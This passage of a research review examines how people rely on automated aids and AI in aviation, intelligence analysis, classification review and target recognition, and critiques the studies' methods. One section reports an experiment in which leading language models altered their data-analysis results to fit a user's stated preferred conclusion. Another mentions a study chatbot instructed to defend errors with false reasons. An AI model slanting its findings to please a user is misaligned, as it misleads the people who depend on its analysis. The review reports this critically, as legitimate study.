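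The US Army has since tested the connection on 17 of its active-duty aviators in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a technical report in the Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's 2026 series. The aviators averaged 39 years of age and almost 2,200 flight hours. Each did four trials of about five minutes in a computer simulation, doing four jobs at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any job to automation at any time, and the program prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two.

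Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust technology. After each trial, they filled in another about the automation they had just used. Those who generally trusted technology also tended to report more trust in this automation, but neither score predicted how much of the time they kept it switched on.

Aviators' use of automation varied by task. Without a prompt, they handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Using the automation improved their scores, but they did not report feeling less busy.

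The more worrying result, which concerns what Lee and See call resolution, is that the aviators used the 70 per cent automation about as much as the 90 per cent version. That may have been sensible if both versions did better than a busy pilot could, or the aviators may not have noticed the difference in five minutes.

Seventeen people are also too few to show that trust has no effect. A simple correlation between two scores would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The study does show that a commander should not use a trust questionnaire to measure how her staff use a system. Its lessons about which jobs people hand over may not apply outside the cockpit. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, pointed out that earlier studies had not compared trust in different kinds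 of technology within a single study, although several theories of trust implied that the kind would matter.

### Nine thousand people and an unknown aircraft

Experiments with more people have to use simpler tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in a 2022 survey. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to features such as tail shape.

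Participants began with five practice rounds without a time limit, and learned after each whether they had been right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some features partly or completely hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

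People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They changed them most often when the advice came from a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred AI advice to human advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

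Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent as scores increased and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. On their account, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

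The curve is real, but it does not establish that interpretation. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct, so it was right in about half the rounds, whatever the label said about testing. With only two possible answers, that is no better than a coin toss. Participants could not easily have known this, so they were responding to how the experimenters described the adviser. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they matched their trust to the adviser's true reliability.

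The sample also included few experts. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 got both knowledge questions completely right. The estimate for the top of the curve therefore depends on a small group.

An additional analysis by Horowitz and Kahn is more informative because it separates useful changes from harmful ones. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were useful, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This supports the idea that knowing about AI helps people use it, although people who know about AI may differ in other ways, such as paying more attention to surveys.

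Inattention may be a serious problem in this study. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than guessing would produce. The results were also very different when Horowitz and Kahn gave the same test to military personnel, although they defend using the public by arguing that there is no reason to expect people who do this job in the military to do it differently.

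### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant again did ten identifications. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

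Kahn and colleagues looked for mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against the guide. They sorted the responses into four kinds.

| | AI advice was right | AI advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant changed her answer to match | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Participant did not follow it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

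The main results were as follows.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Coded as automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Coded as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the best measure of automation bias because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong, the only rounds in which this error was possible. Its figures are also adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are fairly wide (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians) but do not overlap.

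This is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead. The reason may simply be that they could see for themselves when the AI was wrong, as their higher practice scores suggest, while civilians who were guessing had little reason to prefer their own guesses. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill and a poor guide to who was still concentrating by round eight.

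### Two sets of switching rates

Kahn and colleagues report two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. Their tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, while their text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. They do not explain the difference.

The rates in the text are roughly half those in the tables for both groups. The lower rates could result from counting only one kind of change, such as changes after wrong advice, or from dividing by about twice as many rounds. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could change an answer, would not explain the difference, because it would reduce the table figures only to about 12 and 20 per cent.

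The tables are the safer source because they show how many rounds each figure covers, and their 23 per cent for civilians matches the rate in the full nine-country survey. The text is also slightly inconsistent. It gives the cadets' overall rate as 6.5 per cent, which can't be right if the rate was 6.5 with AI advice and 6.1 with human advice. In both the tables and the text, cadets changed their answers between half and two-thirds as often as civilians.

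Kahn and colleagues break down only the rates in the text by label, so these are still useful for comparisons within each group. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was labelled well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was labelled as still in testing. Civilians' rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets base their confidence on evidence of testing, as they are trained to do. That is a sensible way to respond to a label, although in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The aviators experienced a real difference in reliability but did not adjust their use to it.

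### Did both groups reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues found no difference in algorithm aversion, and concluded that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. This conclusion is much weaker than the conclusion about automation bias, because the count of aversion almost certainly includes people who agreed with the AI all along.

Kahn and colleagues say they tested for automation bias only in rounds where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they seem to have included every easy round with AI advice. Each person had five easy rounds, and about four in nine came with AI advice, which makes about 1,560 rounds for the civilians and 524 for the cadets. These totals are close to the 1,592 and 516 rounds they analysed. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept her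 answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

The size of the result also suggests this. If the advice was right in half of the civilians' rounds, the 718 cases of aversion make up nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. For all of these cases to be real rejections, civilians must have first misidentified at least nine in ten of the aircraft in those rounds, which is far worse than guessing.

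If people were as accurate in the easy rounds as during practice, the results can be roughly corrected. Cadets would then have received correct advice after a wrong first answer about 59 times and accepted it about 29 times, or half the time. Civilians would have received such advice about 380 times and accepted it about 78 times, or one time in five. On these estimates, cadets were better than civilians at both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice. Both groups would still have rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice, as Kahn and colleagues say.

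The correction depends on a doubtful assumption, because the practice rounds had no time limit and the easy rounds did. Kahn and colleagues could settle this by rerunning their analysis on only the rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant. They acknowledge that participants who kept their answers may have been confident in them rather than distrustful of the machine.

### From cadets to analysts

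Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and those who choose it may have been more careful or better at recognising aircraft before the training. The cadets were also American and mostly male, while the civilians came from nine countries and were mostly female. An experiment that gave the training to some cadets before others would be far more convincing.

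The three-year gap between the surveys is another difficulty. Kahn and colleagues argue that it matters little because the identification task had not changed and most people's understanding of AI was still at an early stage. But the civilians answered in 2022, before many of them had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. By then, young civilians may also have learned from experience that a machine's confident answer can be wrong. If so, the difference attributed to West Point would reflect a change that happened outside it too. A new survey of American students would be a cheap way to find out.

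An analyst's work differs from the task in ways that could move the results in either direction. She has more time and more training, and she has to defend her judgement to colleagues. On the other hand, she often has no guide against which to check the answer, and the experiment's main result comes from rounds in which checking was possible. The experiment also tested only errors of commission. In the rounds without advice, participants could not revise their answers, so it could not measure what people overlook when a machine gives no alert. For an analyst behind a filter, that may be the larger danger. (Experiments on target recognition come closer to her work.)

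Surveys of attitudes cover more of the military, but they measure only what people say. West Point cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than civilians and also more worried about its dangers. Kahn and colleagues scored each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. Cadets scored 88 on whether AI has many beneficial applications, compared with 73 for civilians, and 36 on whether it is dangerous, compared with 16. The gap was widest on whether AI is sinister, where cadets scored minus 33 and civilians plus 7. On whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, cadets scored minus 7 and civilians plus 27.

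Cadets and civilians, however, had almost identical overall trust scores (0.61 and 0.59), and a participant's score did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. As with the aviators, the questionnaire was a poor predictor of who would rely on the machine.

That also limits what surveys of serving officers can tell us. Paul Lushenko has studied trust in AI among American cadets and in the wider US military, in one case with a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions of a system whose features vary at random. According to Kahn and colleagues, the military respondents in this work trust AI in theory but are conservative about how the military should use and oversee it. People who express caution in a survey may be less cautious on a night shift with 444 reports to read.

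The evidence on intelligence analysts comes mainly from interviews, such as those that the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute published in 2022. Interviews are a good way to learn what analysts want to know about a program before they trust it. Testing whether they then trust it the right amount would require giving them a program with a known error rate and recording which of its outputs they accept.

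## What have experiments with written reports found?

An analyst's software may label the names and places in a report before she reads it. Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018) studied how people work with such labels in *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance Paradigm*. They randomly assigned 458 people to one of three linguistic annotation schemes, which mark what the words in a text refer to or how they relate. Each person then did three simulated intelligence tasks with guidance from an automated aid. People who trusted the aid more performed better across the tasks, and the researchers found no significant evidence that this link depended on the annotation scheme.

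The tasks in the 2018 study probably came from an online game that four of its five researchers had piloted a year earlier. *Human-Assisted Machine Information Exploitation* (Kase, Vanni and colleagues, 2017) describes the pilot, in which players acted as intelligence analysts answering a commander's question under time pressure. They annotated text, identified relations between the things it mentioned and diagrammed those relations. "HAMIE the robot" offered help that varied with the difficulty of the question. The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. If the 2018 study recruited in the same way, few of its 458 participants were analysts.

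The link between trust and performance may also be slight. With 458 people, a simple correlation of only 0.09 would usually count as statistically significant, but it would explain less than one per cent of the variation in performance. The researchers did not assign people to trust or distrust the aid, so some people may have come to trust it because it helped them perform well. Comparing annotation schemes with each other also cannot show whether any of them is better than plain text.

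### Reading with markup and without

*Human Interaction with the Output of Information Extraction Systems* (Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory. In the first, 100 Mechanical Turk workers read lists of 68 sentences about a fictional attack and worked out who would attack what, where and when. Each person solved one puzzle in plain text and one in which software had put brackets and labels around mentions of people, vehicles, countries and events.

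The markup made people slightly slower and less accurate. Forty-six participants scored higher on plain text, 31 scored higher with markup and 23 scored the same on both.

Poor software could explain the first experiment's result, so for the second the researchers made the markup by hand, colouring every phrase that could be an answer and nothing else. They told participants that a program had produced it. Of the 200 people who took part, half had markup and half did not.

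| | Plain text | Marked-up text |
|---|---|---|
| **Software markup** | | |
| Median correct answers, out of seven | 5 | 4.5 |
| Median time | 6.2 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| People who preferred it | 66 | 30 |
| **Hand-made markup** | | |
| Median correct answers, out of seven | 6 | 6 |
| Median time | 5.7 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| People who preferred it | 35 | 89 |

Markup at least as relevant as any existing program could produce still did not improve accuracy, and the difference in time was small enough to be chance. But this time people preferred the markup by a wide margin. An agency that chose its tools by staff preference would have bought this one without gaining accuracy or speed.

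One of the puzzles, described in *Automated information extraction to facilitate comprehension across text difficulty levels* (Zaroukian 2019), suggests why the highlighting didn't help. The target is an embassy, a visiting dignitary or a financial institution. Highlighting helps a reader find these candidates, but the hard part is ruling them out. Some sentences establish that the dignitaries have guards around the clock and that the embassies are also protected. Another reports a rumour that the attackers prefer an unprotected target, so the answer is a financial institution. The solution depends on the rumour, but the colouring rule would presumably have left that sentence unmarked because it names no candidate.

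These results may not generalise far. People can easily read all 68 sentences themselves, so a search tool had little to add, and it might help more with a night's 10,000 reports. Every sentence in the puzzles was also true, whereas real reports are often unreliable and contain much more irrelevant material, as Zaroukian points out. In the first experiment, she found that puzzle difficulty predicted neither accuracy nor time, but this is weak evidence because earlier researchers disagree about which puzzles are hard.

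The second experiment may also have missed some harm from the markup. The researchers reasonably excluded everyone who spent less than two minutes on either puzzle, which is barely enough time to read it. Together with one technical failure, this left 80 people out of 100 with plain text but only 69 with markup. The imbalance could be due to chance, but if the colours led some people to skim and guess, the analysis excluded the people whom the markup harmed most.

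Trust had a correlation of 0.39 with preferring markup but only 0.06 with accuracy. This contradicts Hoye and colleagues less than it seems to. With about 150 people, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true value from about minus 0.1 to 0.2, which includes the sort of weak link that a study of 458 people could detect.

### When the suggested label is wrong

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) tested derivative classifiers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, on a version of their own job. Derivative classifiers are technical specialists who read a document, compare it with an official guide and decide how secret it is. The task resembles an analyst's in that the reviewer must understand a technical text and apply rules to it, and missing a secret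 can do far more damage than classifying a document unnecessarily.

In the first experiment, 14 reviewers each read 24 paragraphs about a weapon system, 16 of them classified. The software gave a correct suggestion for half the paragraphs, a wrong one for a quarter and none for the rest, so two-thirds of its suggestions were correct. The reviewers knew the final decision was theirs.

Reviewers distinguished classified from unclassified paragraphs more accurately when the software's suggestions were correct, and less accurately when they were wrong. The most dangerous error was labelling a classified paragraph as unclassified. When one program made this error and displayed reasons for its suggestion, reviewers' accuracy fell by 25 per cent compared with having no suggestion. Sandia withheld the underlying scores for security reasons, but if reviewers normally caught 80 out of 100 such paragraphs,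 a fall of this size would mean they caught 60.

The reasons shown to reviewers were a list of key terms, the same terms highlighted in the text, and a score. For the incorrect suggestions, the experimenters kept the terms from the correct version and changed only the verdict and the score. Reviewers could therefore see the words that pointed to classified content, but they still tended to accept the "unclassified" verdict. This is a clear error of commission, because the evidence against the suggestion was on the screen.

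A second program that gave the same wrong answer without any reasons caused no significant drop. Stites and colleagues conclude that reviewers complied more when the software gave them more information. That may be right, but the programs also differed in other ways. One used machine learning and gave a score, while the other applied rules from the classification guide. The 25 per cent figure also depends on only about 28 decisions, because each reviewer saw about two classified paragraphs with a wrong, explained suggestion. This was one of six kinds of suggestion compared with the baseline, and the result would not be significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. The evidence that wrong suggestions hurt reviewers' performance overall is much stronger than the evidence about explanations.

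Reviewers who correctly cleared an unclassified paragraph took longer when the software had wrongly suggested it was classified, probably because they reread it looking for classified material. Correct suggestions saved no time, which isn't surprising with ten-line paragraphs.

The second experiment used whole documents, from one page to 113, and an interactive version of the guide. Only seven reviewers took part, each completing between five and 14 documents. On classified documents, correct suggestions doubled the reviewers' accuracy and cut the time they spent on documents they got right by 42 per cent. These are large benefits, and even with so few reviewers, the range of uncertainty for the gain in accuracy, from 43 to 157 per cent, is well above zero.

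This time, accuracy with wrong suggestions was 14 per cent above the baseline, but the range ran from 85 per cent below it to 113 per cent above, which is compatible with almost any effect. Because the suggestions came from a real program, the wrong ones also appeared on different documents from the right ones. The result is therefore not evidence that long documents protect reviewers from bad advice.

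More troublingly, reviewers reported more confidence when they accepted the machine's wrong "unclassified" than when they correctly overruled it. In intelligence work, a supervisor short of time might well send the least confident judgements for a second look. If analysts behave like these reviewers, she would be rechecking mistakes they had already corrected instead of those they had accepted.

Such an aid is worth having only if it is right often enough. Suppose a correct suggestion raises the detection of classified documents by 10 per cent (an invented figure) and a wrong one lowers it by 25 per cent. To break even, the aid would have to be correct for roughly 71 per cent of classified documents, and for more if people become less watchful as its errors become rarer. The reviewers had never used the software before and could not consult colleagues as they normally would. With practice,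 they might have learned when to doubt its suggestions.

### People working with language models

A summary or draft gives an analyst many more claims to check than a label does, and there is much less evidence about how it affects her conclusions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a review published in July 2026, states that none of the papers it covers evaluates whether decisions made with AI-assisted intelligence are better calibrated, faster or more accurate. The closest experiments each measure only part of this, using people or tasks unlike those in intelligence analysis.

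In *Developing HATIT*, Paletz, Kane and colleagues (2024) interviewed intelligence professionals and then built an experiment designed to imitate intelligence work. It simulated a shift handover, in which one person takes over an unfinished analysis from another. The material was 59 documents about a fictional world, totalling hundreds of pages. Some participants had an AI agent called Illuminate, which summarised documents in a conversational style and sorted social media posts by topic. The others worked without it.

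People with Illuminate had a more accurate picture of which teammate knew what. This is useful at a handover, when the person who read the original report is about to leave, but knowing who read a report doesn't show that anyone drew the right conclusion from it. People with Illuminate also reported more frustration and time pressure than those without it. This is the opposite of what buyers expect from a summarising tool, although people who feel rushed aren't necessarily slower. The experiment took place before the release of ChatGPT, so Illuminate is a poor guide to what current models would do. The team built the platform to be reused, and the University of Maryland iSchool lists among the project's questions whether chatbots reduce or worsen "inaccuracy blindness" between shifts.

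*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which people inspected software requirements, the documents that say what a program must do, for wording likely to cause trouble. The task is similar to checking a report for a vague or missing caveat. Using ChatGPT did not significantly change how long the inspection took, and the paper's subtitle describes the effect on the inspection as negative. This suggests that an agency using a chatbot to check reports might gain neither speed nor accuracy.

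In other work, the effect depended on the task. In a trial described by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting. The consultants did two kinds of realistic assignment. One involved generating product ideas, analysing a market and writing persuasively, and the other was a difficult problem about a brand. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the trial's published report (2026), found that AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as hard.

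Consultants are fairly good stand-ins for analysts because they read a lot of material, write for a busy client and have to sound sure of themselves. The result is worrying because the tasks looked alike. An analyst who found that a model wrote good background paragraphs on an armed group might reasonably expect it to judge equally well whether the group had moved its rockets, and have no warning that it would not.

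### Eleven errors in a summary

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested who catches a language model's mistakes by planting mistakes in known places. They gave 77 people from two universities a chatbot based on GPT-4 and three tasks, one of which was to summarise a 700-word scientific article in 15 minutes. The chatbot's version of the article contained up to 11 small factual changes. For example, sneezing flushes out particulates in the original but cells in the altered version. Participants had the original open on the other half of the screen and could check the chatbot's claims against it.

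Liu and colleagues counted how many of the 11 errors remained in each person's summary and compared the counts with a log of every click, scroll and keystroke. People who kept few errors tended to read the article before turning to the chatbot, and then made small edits in particular places. Those who kept many never began by reading the article this way. They scrolled roughly through the page and pasted in long passages at the end.

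Nobody was assigned to read the original first, so the comparison doesn't establish that doing so protects people from a bad summary, though this is plausible. Conscientious people may both read first and check more carefully afterwards, in which case requiring everyone else to read first would help less than the comparison suggests. The count of surviving errors can also mislead, because somebody who wrote a very short summary would keep few errors by leaving out most of the facts, whether or not she had noticed anything wrong.

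The participants also had less freedom to reject the chatbot than an analyst would. The researchers told them to use it, set time limits meant to make them need its help, and warned that they might lose some of their payment if they did not take the work seriously. The study is therefore better evidence of how people who catch errors differ from those who don't than of how many errors would get through in an office.

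In another task, ranking survival equipment, a small group hesitated, typed a question to the chatbot, and then adopted its ranking. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors with convincing but false reasons. A real model has no such instruction, but asking it whether its own answer is right still produces a second statement from the same source, not an independent check.

### Tests of the text alone

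Testing what a model writes is much easier than testing what a reader does with it, and most recent work tests only the writing. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) had language models sort, prioritise and write up reports about hackers, as analysts at a security company would. When the models picked out relevant articles, their precision was typically below 0.40, meaning that they should have rejected more than six of every ten articles they accepted. Their priority scores were correct 55 to 60 per cent of the time. The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, both old by now, and newer ones may well do better. The paper suggests that accepting too many articles could add to analysts' workload, which is likely, but it measured the models' accuracy and not analysts' time.

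The July review distinguishes writing a report from producing verified intelligence, and argues that most papers overlook the difference. Models can already write reports. One system in the review wrote reports whose citations were 96 per cent accurate. At that rate, if errors are independent, a report with 25 citations has only a 36 per cent chance of having every citation right. In another evaluation the review covers, no model wrote reports of a quality acceptable to analysts when the task was to work out who was behind a complex attack.

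Checking citation accuracy also doesn't catch overstatement. A summary that stated the hearsay from the driver's cousin as fact would still cite the right document and could pass the check. To catch the mistake, a tester has to judge the meaning of every sentence and compare how strongly the summary and the original state the claim.

### "I want to show that"

A model can also have all the evidence, analyse it correctly, and then report something else because of how the user phrased the request. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested this in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, a working paper from February. They invented five years of price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, so they knew the correct answer. After a merger, prices rose by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and not at all in three others, an average of about 4 per cent by the end.

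Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which could write and run their own statistical code. In a neutral prompt, they asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second prompt, they changed only one thing, telling the model that the user wanted to show that hospitals do. In the third, they told it that the user wanted to show that hospitals do not. They ran each prompt 30 times per model, or 15 for Google's models, and then repeated the experiment with the same numbers relabelled as shop revenues.

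Under the neutral prompt, the most accurate models were recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Their results were often also the ones that changed most when the prompt asked for a particular conclusion. When asked to show that prices had not risen, these models produced much smaller figures for the rise from the same data. The pattern was broadly the same for the shops.

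Allen and Peterson suggest that the two things may have the same cause. A model that can analyse a dataset in several defensible ways can get closer to the truth than a cruder model with only one method, but it also has more ways to reach whatever result the user seems to want.

Part of the trade-off may instead come from how it was measured. The score for giving way is the share of the original estimate that disappears under pressure. A model that drops from 4 per cent to 1 per cent scores badly because it has lost three-quarters of its estimate, while a model that wrongly finds no effect, whichever way the user asks, scores as perfectly steady. The best models also lost the most when each analysis was graded on its methods and results together, but models with high grades have more room to drop. With only 14 models, it is hard to say how much of the pattern would remain under a different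 measure.

The practical finding does not depend on the trade-off. Some of the best models available at the time changed their estimates when the user stated a preference, and they should not have done. Allen and Peterson respond to the objection that a user who says "I want to show" is asking for an advocate. They reply that a helpful assistant could present the result kindly, add caveats or suggest other analyses without changing the number. This is surely right for an analyst. If she asks a model to show that the group did not move rockets, and it changes its estimate to fit, she may take the answer as support for what she already believed.

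This test gave the model the complete data, unlike the one-sided search about the black pickup. The model still favoured the user's view, so better sources would not have helped. Rewording the request as a neutral question would help, and it takes no extra work. But the experiment tested models on hospital prices and had no human readers, so it cannot show how often analysts make slanted requests or whether they would notice the bias in the answer.

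### Which jobs researchers have tried on people

Of the six jobs that software does with reports, these experiments cover tagging best. They cover filtering and translating least, and those are the jobs where an analyst has the smallest chance of catching an error herself.

| Job | People tested in these experiments | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | None; *CyberThreat-Eval* tested models | Whether analysts reach worse conclusions when a filter drops a relevant report |
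| Translating | None | Whether analysts notice a doubtful translation and go back to the recording |
| Tagging | Online workers, and 21 places filled by expert document reviewers | Intelligence analysts with large, unreliable collections |
| Combining | Probably online players, who linked people and events with a program's help | Whether people notice that several reports repeat one source |
| Summarising | University participants, and people in a simulated intelligence handover | Whether a lost caveat changes the final judgement |
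| Drafting | Consultants, on business assignments | Whether a machine's proposed key judgement displaces the analyst's own |

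## What have experiments with imagery and targeting displays found?

Researchers have been testing automated help with military imagery since at least 1980. The usual aid draws a box around something that may be a target, and the user decides whether it is one. The user can check a box around a lorry in clear daylight video in a moment, but a box around a smear on a radar picture takes much longer. To find a target the aid has missed, the user has to search the whole picture.

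### Twelve air force analysts

The most direct evidence on working analysts comes from an Israeli study, *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007), which tested 12 air force specialists in synthetic aperture radar. This long-range airborne radar produces detailed images that look nothing like photographs. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them military targets and the rest distractors, and the analysts clicked on everything they took for a target. The images came in blocks of 12, and in half the blocks red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated recognition program had picked out.

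In each block, 80, 50 or 33 per cent of the marked objects were real targets, and the researchers told the analysts which figure applied. Each block also had a matching block without rectangles, made from mirror images of the same pictures.

| Marks that were real targets | Targets found, with aid | Targets found, without | Distractors wrongly chosen, with aid | Distractors wrongly chosen, without |
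|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

The analysts found more targets with the best aid, but they also chose more distractors. They found fewer targets and chose fewer distractors with the worst aid. The effect on targets was clear, but the effect on distractors was borderline. If there had been 100 targets and 100 distractors, the best aid would have led to 13 more hits and 10 more false alarms. That trade-off might be acceptable to an officer deciding where to send a second drone, but it might not be when the decision is what to bomb.

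Setter and her co-authors conclude that the aid changed how willing the analysts were to call something a target, without changing how well they could recognise one. They measured recognition with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard score from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If a person only becomes more willing to say "target", both terms rise and d′ barely changes. The d′ calculated from the average rates in the table is almost the same with the best aid (1.16) as without it (1.12).

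The reported d′ is higher with the 33 per cent aid than without any aid (1.33 against 1.08), but d′ calculated from the average rates is lower (0.87 against 1.06). Although averaging individual scores can give a different result from scoring the averages, a reversal this large is odd. The experiment shows no reliable effect on recognition in either direction, but with only 12 analysts it could have missed a modest one.

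These analysts adjusted to the aid's quality, unlike the army aviators who used 70 per cent automation about as much as 90 per cent automation. Their expertise may have helped, and so may knowing the figure in advance. Setter and colleagues argue that the adjustment would be more useful if a program gave a separate confidence level for each object, because analysts would then become more willing to say "target" only where a target was more likely.

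### More confident, no more accurate

In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, but no evidence emerged that they had destroyed any. A launcher could move off within three to five minutes of firing. The US Air Force wanted software to help crews find launchers on radar, and in early 1995 it flew a modified fighter past a real Scud launcher in Florida. A communications van and a lorry that looked like the launcher on radar stood nearby.

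See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, had 12 volunteers from an Ohio air base look for the launcher in 180 of these images, once with help and once without. None had used radar on operations, though nine had taken part in similar experiments. To provide the help, a real algorithm picked out strong radar returns, and the researchers put boxes around its top four choices.

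The volunteers located the launcher 79 per cent of the time both with and without the boxes, and took about five and a half seconds either way. But with the boxes, their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. Measuring confidence alone would therefore have made the boxes look helpful. Zelnio and Fendley avoided this problem in their work on several types of sensor by measuring accuracy, time, confidence and trust separately.

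Although the averages were identical, accuracy differed greatly between images. The volunteers found the launcher 88 per cent of the time when the boxes included all three vehicles, 80 per cent when the boxes included the launcher and the lorry, and 71 per cent when all four boxes were on empty ground. See and colleagues conclude that a completely wrong set of boxes was worse than no aid.

That is likely, but the two figures come from different sets of images. The unaided 79 per cent covers all 180 images, while the 71 per cent covers only the 60 in which the algorithm had missed every vehicle. Some of those 60 may have been harder for people too. Despite the false boxes, the volunteers found every launcher on open ground, where vehicles stood out, but only 51 per cent among scattered trees. Testing people on the same 60 images without boxes would separate the harm done by the boxes from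 the difficulty of the images.

Counting false alarms can also mislead, and the 88 per cent figure is an example. Only one of the four boxes in those images was on the launcher, so the other three were false alarms. But two of those three were on vehicles parked beside the launcher, and the researchers had told the volunteers to look for three bright spots close together. A box on the wrong vehicle probably helped people look in the right place.

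### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 earlier studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) and fitted a line relating the reliability of each aid to how much it helped or hurt performance. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of about 70 per cent, and people tended to do worse with an aid below that level than with none.

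An aid can do harm even when people are free to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, which puts the threshold at around 75 per cent reliability, explains that people rely on an aid less as it gets worse, but may keep relying on it after they would do better to ignore it.

Suppose an analyst working alone is right 75 per cent of the time, and on a busy shift she accepts the aid's answer unchecked in four cases out of ten. If the aid is right 60 per cent of the time, her overall accuracy is:

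(0.6 × 75) + (0.4 × 60) = 69 per cent

With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, it would be 81 per cent. In this simple case, the aid helps her only if it is more accurate than she is. If she were right only half the time on her own, the 60 per cent aid would help her.

The threshold therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the aid, and the thresholds in imagery experiments don't cluster around 70 per cent. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (2022), Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked participants, most of them online, to look for a letter T with a centred crossbar among shapes whose crossbars were off-centre. Participants judged 79 per cent of images correctly without an aid, and did better with a simulated aid even when it was right only half the time. The ship studies in the table below come from a review of older work by See and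 colleagues.

| Task | How often the aid was right | Accuracy compared with no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Naming one of seven types of ship in infrared images (1990) | 50, 70 or 90% | Better at every level |
| The same, with two to eight seconds to decide (1991) | 50, 70 or 90% | Clearly better only at 70 and 90% |
| The same, with distorted images (1991) | 60 or 90% | Better at both levels |
| Marking targets on radar images (2007) | 33, 50 or 80% of marks | No clear change in recognition |
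| Finding a T (2022) | 50 to 95% | Better at every level |

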